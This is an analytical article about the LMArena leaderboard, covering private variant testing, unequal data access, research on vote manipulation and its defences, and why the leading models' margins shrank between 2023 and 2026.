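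Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Both had done well in Cohere's own tests, each slightly ahead on some benchmarks. If voters had liked them equally, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time, so one was probably better on the Arena. Some of the margins of error were more than 20 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 70.

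Pairs of models are only a limited test of what a company could do with 27. But they show that two versions a developer considers about equally good can get very different Arena ratings, and the developer would not know which to pick without the votes.

### Who gets the battles

Singh and colleagues thought private testing was one of several ways the Arena favoured large companies. They also examined how often models appeared in battles. On its busiest day, Google's most frequently shown model took part in 34% of the battles they collected, as did OpenAI's. The figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

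These percentages probably overstate the usual rates, for the same reason that the best of several ratings is too high. The 5,800 battles would come to only about 60 a day if spread evenly over three months. A model that appeared in 20% of battles on average could easily reach 30% on its highest day by chance. Still, chance can't explain a tenfold difference between companies. Part of that difference comes from the Arena's policy of showing the best models more often, since the biggest labs often have several of them.

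Over the whole period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit labs combined. The 83 models with only their weights published received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

The Arena objected to the 8.9% figure because its own statistics put open models' share of battles at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The 8.9% covers only fully open models, and adding the other group of open models raises the share to 38.6%, close to the Arena's number. Singh and colleagues are still right that fully open models received little data.

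The totals also reflect how many models each group had. About 120 of the 243 models were proprietary, and they received 61.4% of the data, or about 0.5% each. The average was about 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open one. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one, a much smaller gap than the one between company totals. The advantage comes largely from having many models on the Arena, including private ones.

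### Models that stopped appearing

The Arena had officially retired 47 models by spring 2025, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, most without any announcement. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Old models eventually have to be retired to make room for new ones. Their ratings stay on the leaderboard, but they can no longer win or lose on new kinds of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated how this might affect the rankings, using four invented models, A to D, and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Prompts came mainly from the first task for 1,000 battles, then shifted towards the second for another 1,000.

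When D stayed for both halves, it could beat B on the second task. When D left after the first half, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. B and C then ranked too high and A and D too low, even though none of the models had changed.

A second simulation had seven models and 2,000 battles. The ratings ranked the models correctly when any two could meet. When pairings were restricted, the ratings misordered the four middle and lower models, D to G, because few battles linked them to the rest.

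Singh and colleagues chose the conditions in both simulations to make the problem visible. They didn't show how many places any real model had gained or lost in this way. The Arena's prompts have changed a lot since 2023, so some ratings of retired models are probably inaccurate. But the effect is likely larger for old models in the lower half of the rankings than for current leaders, which are still regularly compared with one another.

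### Did every company have the same chance?

The Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could submit as many private variants as it liked if there was capacity, and that larger companies submitted more because they made more models. It pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four Cohere variants, but the Arena's number includes models that can interpret images.

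Cohere's nine tests are good evidence that a smaller company could get private testing if it asked, but weaker evidence that smaller developers knew they could ask. The Arena noted that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. A lab that read the earlier rules might well have missed this, which could explain why Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

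Limited capacity also leaves room for unequal treatment. The Decoder reported that the Arena told critics it tried to meet all testing requests "within our capacity" and let developers decide how many variants to test. If requests exceed the available votes, someone has to choose whose variants to test first. The evidence doesn't show that the Arena deliberately favoured certain companies when making that choice, but the companies with the most models gained the most from the system.

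### The rules in 2026

At the time of the audit, the Arena could list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing before its release. A developer could therefore release its luckiest variant with the full selection bias still in its score. Under rules LMArena published in May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes.

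The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer include the ten-variant threshold. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has collected "enough" votes after release, but it doesn't specify how many.

Fresh votes do remove selection bias, as the Arena argues, because the voters who cast them played no part in choosing the variant. How fast this happens depends on whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, and all votes have equal weight, the remaining bias is

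initial bias × earlier votes / (earlier votes + fresh votes)

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, collects 3,000 votes on each, and picks the highest-rated one. Its rating would be about 12 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, it would still be about 7 points too high, and after 9,000, about 3. If the Arena counted only the new votes, the bias would disappear immediately, but the rating would be less precise until more votes came in.

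The Arena has done something similar at least once. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't include a reason, so the recalculation may have been unrelated to private testing.

The 2026 rules are stricter about the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer can put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, the Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These conditions were already in the 30 April 2026 version of the Arena's rules.

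The rules for rejected variants have changed much less. Developers can still test several private variants, with no stated limit beyond the system's capacity, and can withdraw a variant at any time. The Arena gives them the results privately and then removes the variants. Once the Arena begins testing a public model, however, the developer can't stop the test, and the Arena will publish the score. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to treat private variants the same way, publishing every score, and to set a strict limit on their number. The Arena has adopted neither proposal.

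LMArena did act on the complaint about retired models, which it now records in a public list. It seems to have become less open about vote data. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that others could reproduce it, but the 2026 rules mention only "a fraction" of the data. Even the full public vote record would leave out rejected private variants, so outsiders still couldn't tell how many versions a company had tried.

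### When the ranked companies are customers

Private testing has also become part of a large business. The Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and gives customers detailed analyses of how models perform with the Arena's users. According to Constantin, its annualised revenue was $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December figure. The Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by usage, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

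This creates a conflict of interest, since the Arena depends on payments from companies whose models it ranks. The market research firm Sacra warned in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of influence could damage public trust. The Arena also charges by use, so if it earns more when customers test more, a strict limit on private variants would probably cost it money.

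The Arena responds that customers can't buy votes. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports that paid evaluations use the same anonymous voting as the public leaderboard, and puts the number of pre-release tests at more than 300. The Arena also argues in its FAQ that private testing benefits users, because companies always try many versions before a release and testing them on the site gives the public a say in which ones go forward.

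These are good safeguards against crude favouritism, because voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can't reward a paying customer. There is also no evidence that a payment has ever changed a public rating. But anonymity doesn't prevent selection bias, which arises even when every vote is honest. A customer that pays for more tests gets more chances at a lucky score and more information about what voters like. Readers can't judge how much this matters without knowing how many private variants each company tested before its release, and the Arena's rules don't require anyone to disclose that number.

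## Manipulated votes and added entrants: what experiments show

Besides private testing, researchers have studied the effects of dishonest votes, and of choosing prompts or entering extra models to help a favoured model. They worked almost entirely on copies of the Arena's past votes, not on the live site. In these simulations, a small share of dishonest votes moved some models many places in the ranking, and votes could help a model even when they came from battles in which it didn't appear.

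### How a vote between two models can help another

Suppose each pair of the invented models Ash, Birch and Cedar battles 100 times. Birch beats Ash 52 times, and Ash and Birch each beat Cedar 64 times. This puts Birch first, with 116 wins to Ash's 112. Some voters who want Ash to come first then vote for Cedar in ten battles that Birch should have won.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
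| Wins, honest votes | 112 | 116 | 72 |
| Rating, honest votes | 1,029 | 1,038 | 933 |
| Wins, ten votes changed | 112 | 106 | 82 |
| Rating, ten votes changed | 1,028 | 1,014 | 958 |

Ash is now first, 14 points ahead of Birch, although Ash's rating has hardly changed and Birch still wins 52 of the 100 battles between them. Changing five votes would have been enough to put Ash first.

When every pair of models has battled equally often, the Bradley–Terry method ranks them by total wins. The Borda count, an election rule, works similarly. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Fleisig and colleagues drew on earlier mathematical work linking the two methods and argued that the Arena shares the Borda count's known weaknesses. One is that a candidate's supporters can hurt its main rival by ranking the rival below candidates they like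 less, just as Ash's supporters voted for Cedar. On the real Arena, some pairs meet far more often than others, so total wins alone don't determine the ranking. The Arena's weighting corrects for this, which brings the ranking closer to a Borda count.

The result also depends on which models take part. Adding a fourth model, Elm, to the original honest votes puts Ash first. Elm loses to Ash 70 times in 100 but to Birch only 60 times, which brings Ash to 182 wins and Birch to 176. Fleisig and colleagues use the term "strategic nomination" for entering models to produce this effect. It works because the results don't fit a single scale. If they did, Birch would do better than Ash against Elm as well.

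### Recognising anonymous models

A strategic voter has to know which models wrote the answers. The Arena hides the names, but a model's typical wording and answer length can identify it.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the Arena's team to test whether the model behind an answer could be identified. They collected 50 answers to every test prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, such as maths questions, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using only the length of an answer also worked better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself worked over 90% of the time, but the Arena discards votes from such conversations.

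Other teams had somewhat less success. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 for about 79% of answers to new prompts. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recognised 91–100% of the answers from three open models but wrongly attributed 10–13% of other models' answers to them. Fleisig and colleagues identified most of the open models they tested with over 80% precision. Their precision for three OpenAI models was only 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

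Recognising a particular model on the live site would be harder than these figures suggest, because it writes so few of the answers. In the tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the target model had written half of them. Suppose it writes one answer in a hundred, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 answers, the classifier would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six votes based on its results would go to other models.

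A developer promoting its own model could recognise it more easily than an outsider could. Huang, Nasr and colleagues pointed out that the developer knows what the model was trained on and can keep records of what it writes. Developers also have the most to gain from a higher rating.

### How many dishonest votes it takes

The four studies used different sets of past votes and measured success differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

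| Study | Votes on record | Models | Dishonest votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 55,000 | 64 | 10% of votes | Three test models rose at least 4 places |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | 129 | 3,127 | One model rose from 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 129 | 20,000 | Average rise of about 10 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 55 | Up to 10,000 | Rises of up to 20 places |

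Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of the votes on record. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted only votes in battles where the favoured model appeared. Voters can't choose when that happens, so collecting those votes took 206,000 battles, equal to about 12% of all battles on record. Moving a model in the top five up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes.

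In simulations by Min and colleagues, 20,000 votes raised a model by an average of 4 places when the manipulator voted only for that model, and by about 10 when the manipulator also voted in battles between other models. The model still rose 5 or 6 places when it appeared in none of the new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gains by about one place at most. These simulations assumed that the manipulator knew every model's name. When the names were unavailable in half of the battles, the gain fell to between 4 and 6 places. The models started at 92nd place on average, so the results are only weak evidence of how easily someone could get a model to first place.

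Careless votes can change models' rankings too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of their three test models rose five places and another fell five. Some of this movement is probably noise from a small sample. When they instead made 1% of the votes dishonest, one of the models they were trying to promote fell two places.

In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places and eight could reach the top five. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had more votes. The models that moved most easily had many rivals within 50 points above them, so a model can rise 20 places with a fairly small change in rating.

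### Comparison with the live leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues simulated dishonest votes making up as much as 10% of the total. On the live text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, that share would be about 924,000 votes. The 2% that was enough for a rise of two or three places would be about 185,000. When the researchers varied the size of the dataset, the number of dishonest votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion. A larger leaderboard is therefore harder to manipulate, but only because it takes more votes. Some of the Arena's specialised leaderboards have only about 100,000 votes, as many as the simulations used.

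The total can also be misleading for a new model, whose rating depends mostly on its own battles. Suppose a model has 3,000 honest votes and wins half of its battles. Sixty dishonest wins would raise its rating by about 7 points, the size of the lead at the top of the leaderboard that November. The gain would shrink to less than 1 point once the model had 30,000 honest votes, but by then its developer might already have advertised the early score. The site also shows new models more often, which gives a dishonest voter more chances to vote for them. When Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles on the live site in October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models released two days later.

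### Choosing the prompts or the competitors

A person can raise a model's rating while voting honestly and without knowing which models are answering. Someone who always asks about the subject a model handles best will, on average, help that model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of real battles in a single language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Selecting prompts by other traits, such as maths or creativity, moved models by up to 14 places.

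This is difficult to separate from ordinary use. If thousands of Hungarian speakers joined the Arena at once and asked questions in Hungarian, their use would be legitimate, but the effect on the ratings would be much the same. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on why people chose the prompts, which the votes don't record.

To test strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model would help the favourite most. Unlike private variants, these copies serve only to change the comparison. One model jumped from 19th to 4th, but the average best gain was under three places. Combining added entrants with chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten.

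Adding ten copies of a model was also a large intervention, because each copy added its own battles. An average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add about 36,000, more than a third of the original total. To do the same on the live site, the Arena would have to accept ten near-identical models and collect all those votes.

Ordinary entrants can have a smaller effect of the same kind. Leaving out one family of models, such as all the Claude models, shifted some of the others by one to four places relative to each other. Part of this shift came from having fewer battles, because removing the same number of battles at random also moved some models.

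### When two votes decide first place

A tiny change to the votes can alter a ranking even if nobody has tried to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched a public set of 57,477 past Arena votes for the few that most affected the ranking. Removing two of them, or 0.003%, put the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo in first place instead of the January 2024 version.

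In both of the removed votes, the November version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such losses have an unusually large effect because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability. Even so, removing one would raise the rating of a model with 5,000 battles and a typical mix of opponents by only about 0.16 points. Removing two can therefore reverse the order only if the models are within about a third of a point of each other, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.05%. Models that close are practically tied, and their order is close to random.

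Using the same method, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games, about 0.015%, would change the top team. Basketball results don't depend on voters, so this sensitivity isn't in itself a sign of bad votes. On MT-Bench, by contrast, replacing GPT-4 with Claude 1 at the top required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments, almost 3%. The researchers suggested that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. The MT-Bench data also covered only six models, so a near tie for first was less likely.

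*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this work to added and reversed votes. On the same Arena votes, reversing three or removing five was enough to change first place. The removal figure is higher than the earlier figure of two because both methods use shortcuts instead of trying every combination, so neither is sure to find the smallest number.

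Their results also show that the damage is limited. Reversing thirty votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, left about 99% of pairs of models in the same order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. A stricter test required a lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by enough that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on the Arena, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19, which is still very few, although they would have to be exactly the right 19.

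Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena dataset, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The Arena avoids this by keeping retired models' battles in the calculation.

### Defences

Researchers have proposed a defence for each of these weaknesses, and the Arena already uses some of them.

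| Weakness | Proposed defence | Known Arena measures |
|---|---|---|
| One person or program casts many votes | Logins, limits per account, bot checks | Bot checks, limits per internet address |
| Voters recognise the models | Reject or give less weight to repeated prompts | Discards votes after a model names itself, caps common prompts |
| A user's votes favour one model | Compare each user's votes with normal voting | Removes users with anomalous patterns |
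| Prompts favour one model | Give groups of similar prompts equal weight | Separate leaderboards by topic, but no known correction to the overall rating |
| Added entrants favour one model | Limit similar entries, change the weighting | Can retire models, but keeps their battles |
| Leaders are nearly tied | Collect more informative votes, report uncertainty | Shows confidence intervals and rank spreads |

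Bot checks alone are not enough to stop automated voting. In a live test, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 votes despite the Arena's protections. They voted only for ties to avoid favouring any model, and the Arena had 2 million votes at the time, so 100 more could hardly have affected the ratings. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that the Arena was adding logins and more bot checks.

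These measures work mainly by making manipulation more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues expressed the cost as

total cost = (N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per battle + cost of recognising the models

where N is the number of battles and m is the most that one account may take part in. With no defences, the last term dominates, and they put it at no more than $440. If the Arena limited each account to 100 battles, the 206,000 battles in their example would require 2,060 accounts. If it also accepted each prompt only once, an outsider would need new data to recognise the models every time, at about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 in total. A developer that could recognise its own model's answers would avoid most of that expense.

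Statistical tests can catch a user whose votes differ from everyone else's, but they have trouble catching someone who imitates ordinary voters. The leaderboard makes imitation easier by showing which models people usually prefer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate ratings would help expose imitators but would also mislead honest readers. Dishonest votes are also hard to tell from differences in taste. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students compare answers to open-ended questions and found very low agreement among them, despite clear instructions and unlimited time.

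Min and colleagues tried discarding the least likely votes instead, ignoring any result in which a model with an expected win rate above 70% lost. This reduced the average gain from manipulation to 6 or 7 places, but it would also distort honest ratings. A model that should win 75% of its battles against a rival would seem to win all of them, because its losses would be discarded.

For added entrants, Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry calculation that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Arena's rules (2026) also let it retire a model when a newer one in the same series is available. This could limit the number of near-copies on the site but wouldn't undo their effect on the ratings.

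None of these studies documents a large manipulation of the live leaderboard. In a note included in the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempts. That statement is almost two years old and covers only attempts the Arena had noticed. The Arena now removes users for anomalous voting, but this doesn't prove that they tried to manipulate the ratings, since unusual patterns can also come from carelessness or an automated script.

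## Gemini 2.5 Pro and after: why leads became smaller

The lead at the top shrank from 51 points after GPT-4 Turbo arrived in November 2023 to 7 points in November 2026. It shrank even though, by 2025, developers had several methods that could raise a model's rating, including training on Arena data and testing private variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that prompted Lambert's comment, arrived between those dates with one of the largest jumps on record.

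### How far ahead Gemini 2.5 Pro was

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Lambert's post put its lead at "40+" points, slightly more than the figure in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* (Buntz, 2025). The Arena called the jump the largest ever, while Lambert called it the second largest.

Neither description fits the ratings published when each model arrived. GPT-4 Turbo's jump was 51 points and GPT-4o's was 56. In May 2024, GPT-4o had 1,309 points and the model it displaced, the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, had 1,253, according to Creative Collaboration's *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024). Gemini 2.5 Pro's jump would therefore rank third at best.

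Later votes and refits changed the order of the jumps. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of 2 April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 36 points above Grok 3, the highest-rated of the earlier models. By then GPT-4o's jump had shrunk to 29 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 64. Lambert's ranking was therefore correct according to the ratings at the time. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's jump and GPT-4o's could still be due to chance, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 5,121 votes and a margin of error of 8 points.

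GPT-4o's 56-point lead came from an internal chart of votes cast before its release. OpenAI had tested at least three versions under code names, so selection bias could have added 5 to 8 points. The first version had also attracted a lot of attention online, and the people who came to try a mystery model may have voted differently from the Arena's usual voters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead shrank within days because OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The updated model had 1,406 points on 2 April, 34 fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked first with style control, so length and formatting don't explain its position.

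### First place since 2023

The next table compares each new leader with the best model before it. The early figures come from around the time the new model took the lead, and the later figures come from a subsequent leaderboard.

| New leader | Previous best | Early jump | Later jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4 | 51 | 64 |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | – | −3 |
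| GPT-4 Turbo (new version), April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 56 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-4o (new version), August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental | 17 | – |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 models | – | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Grok 3 | About 40 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (new version), June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May) | 24 | 32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 13 |
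| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | – |

The August 2024 figure is from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard*. Google announced the 24-point gain in June 2025, and Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the leaderboard from 12 June, shows the new version 32 points ahead. For 2026, the table combines the ratings of 22 November with the dates when models joined, so the model with the previous best rating may not have ranked first at the time.

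The table leaves out some changes of first place, including three in November 2024, when Google and OpenAI traded it within eight days. It does show that small jumps are not new. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 but was rated 3 points below it a year later, so the two were practically tied.

A jump is the difference in rating between a new leader and the model it displaced, which may come from the same company. To measure a company's lead over its competitors, we need the gap between its best model and the best model from any other company.

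| Date | Leader | Lead over next model | Lead over next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | GPT-4 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 November 2023 | GPT-4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 64 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 56 | 63 |
| August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 17 |
| 2 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 34 |
| 12 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 32 | 53 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 or less | 8 |
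| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 7 | 15 |

As late as June 2025, Google led the next company by 53 points, almost as large a lead as OpenAI had in 2023 and 2024. Leads rose and fell for two years rather than shrinking steadily, and the 2026 figures include no large ones.

The comparison is less certain because the Arena changed its methods, especially between June 2025 and March 2026, when it made style control the default and began weighting battles differently. It also replaced its data pipeline in January 2026, though it reported only minimal changes in the rankings. Figures from within 2026 are easier to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both March and November, even though the Arena began counting votes from direct chat in between.

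Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap between the leading companies had narrowed. The top four were about 97 points apart in its previous edition and 22 apart in March 2026. The gap had widened by 22 November. Google, Meta and Anthropic made all of the top 15 models on the Arena's leaderboard, and the 15th had 1,493 points, so the fourth company was at least 34 points behind Google.

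### How training for voters could cancel out

Lambert attributed GPT-4 Turbo's jump to progress being faster before models were trained for the benchmark. This is puzzling at first because such training usually makes scores rise faster, as it did in Cohere's experiment with Arena data.

The explanation makes more sense once we remember that ratings are relative. The gap between two models is roughly

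difference in ability + difference in tuning for voters

Suppose three hypothetical models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are equally capable, and tuning a model for voters' tastes adds 60 points to its rating. If Ash's developer does this first, Ash leads by 60 points. Ash loses its lead when Birch's developer does the same, and all three models are level again once Cedar's developer follows. After that, a model can lead only by being more capable or better tuned than the others. Early leads could therefore have been large because only some developers had tuned their models for voters.

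This would explain small leads, but not slow progress, because the ratings of tuned models would still rise further above those of older, untuned ones. For progress to slow too, the gains from tuning would have to run out. Cohere's experiment provides some evidence that they do, since most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data.

To confirm this account, we would need to know when each developer began tuning its models for voters and how many points the tuning added, but developers don't publish this. An ideal test would put tuned and untuned versions of each leading model on the Arena in several different years. If Lambert is right, the leads in 2023 should be much larger among tuned models than among untuned ones, and the difference should shrink as more developers tune their models.

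Llama 4 Maverick comes closest to such a test. The released version entered in 32nd place, and models around that rank had about 1,280 points that month, so it was probably about 135 points below the version Meta had optimised for chat. That gap is larger than any lead in the table, so tuning can make enough difference for Lambert's explanation to work, though this doesn't show who was tuning in 2023.

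GPT-4o's rating rose a lot, but this gave it almost no lead. Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o* says that OpenAI's updates raised it from 1,285 points to 1,360 in about six months, and attributes this to "aggressive human preference-hacking". The post equates the gain with a 70% win rate, but 75 points corresponds to 61%. With style control, the newest version lost about 50 points but stayed first, because the other top models fell too. It led the ordinary ranking for only a day before Google overtook it. We would expect this if rivals were all tuning their models to human preferences, but also if their models were all getting better.

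The timing fits this explanation less well. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it was already comparing several versions on the Arena. Arena (2025) counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made two of the largest recorded jumps, so large jumps continued after Arena-targeted training became common.

### Was progress faster in 2023?

Following the highest rating over time can test Lambert's claim about the speed of progress. The ordinary ratings below all come from the leaderboard of 2 April 2025, to avoid comparing ratings from different calculations. The style-controlled ratings come from December 2025 and later, when the scale seems to have been fairly stable.

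| From | To | Time | Ordinary ratings | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 months | +64 (8 a month) | +27 (3.5 a month) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months | +190 (11 a month) | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 months | – | +190 (7 a month) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9 months | – | +24 (under 3 a month) |

Progress at the top of the leaderboard was slower before GPT-4 Turbo than after it, with or without style control. GPT-4 Turbo's jump was large because almost eight months of progress came in a single release. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other company overtook it before GPT-4 Turbo was released that November.

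After that, first place changed hands much more often. It changed at least ten times between the arrivals of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 190-point rise between them came in steps of 19 or less on average. If a rival had released a model halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in ability, the 64-point jump would have become two jumps of 32, with no change in how fast models were improving.

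Time between leaders can't explain every jump, though. GPT-4o arrived only five weeks after the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month after Grok 3. At 11 points a month, each jump would have been about 12 points, but both were far larger.

More frequent releases don't explain the small leads of 2026 either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon joined the Arena almost eight months apart, about as long as the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Argon was only 17 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the November ratings, while 27 points separate GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in the style-controlled ratings. The jump would have been smaller even if nobody had released a model in between, so something else must have slowed the rise in ratings.

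### More companies near the top

The Arena had 22 models in its first three months in 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2024), and 427 in November 2026. But the size of the lead depends less on this total than on how many companies could plausibly take first place. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models near the top in 2023, when Google's best model was 205 points behind OpenAI's in Stanford HAI's figures. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of each other, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were less than 80 points behind the leader.

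More competitors make a large lead less likely even if nothing else changes. Suppose the rating of each company's best model is drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points. The average gap between the best and second-best models is then as follows.

| Companies | Average lead |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 points |
| 3 | 34 points |
| 4 | 29 points |
| 6 | 25 points |
| 10 | 21 points |

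Going from two companies to six would cut the average lead by almost half. For the lead to fall to 8 points, as it was in March 2026, the companies would also have to be closer in quality, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Both changes seem to have happened. Companies can also catch up quickly. Meta's best model had 1,335 points in March 2026, and by November its new model, Muse Wonder, had 1,512.

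The lead over the next model has also shrunk because companies now list several versions of the same model. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon ranked first, second and third. Google led Meta by 15 points, about twice the gap between Google's own top two models.

### What the capability index adds

A large lead could also mean that the leading model really was much more capable than the others. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

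This supports the idea that OpenAI had few serious rivals in 2023, but not that GPT-4 Turbo was a great advance in ability. GPT-4 Turbo came out during those 352 days and didn't take the lead from GPT-4, even though Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader. On the Arena, GPT-4 Turbo was 51 points ahead within about a week.

The index isn't precise enough to rule out a modest improvement. Epoch AI calculates it from more than 50 benchmarks, but early models have fewer results, and the scores have margins of error of several points. Still, if GPT-4 Turbo had been much more capable than GPT-4, it should have scored higher.

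A better explanation is that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo more pleasant to chat with, perhaps using feedback from ChatGPT's users. Much of its lead over the original GPT-4 later disappeared, probably because of style control. Much of GPT-4 Turbo's jump may therefore have come from tuning, whether or not OpenAI was aiming for a higher Arena rating.

OpenAI's o1 led the index for 98 days. Its lead ended on 25 March 2025, the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly took first place there as well. It scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 18.8% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, the best result at the time. Buntz listed some tests on which rivals did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8%. On factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%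 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.9%.

Lambert also found Gemini 2.5 Pro "bland" next to GPT-4.5 and Claude. This is one person's impression, but it makes a charming style a less likely explanation for the model's votes. Greater ability was probably a large part of its jump. Google credited both a better base model and improved post-training, so how much tuning contributed is unknown.

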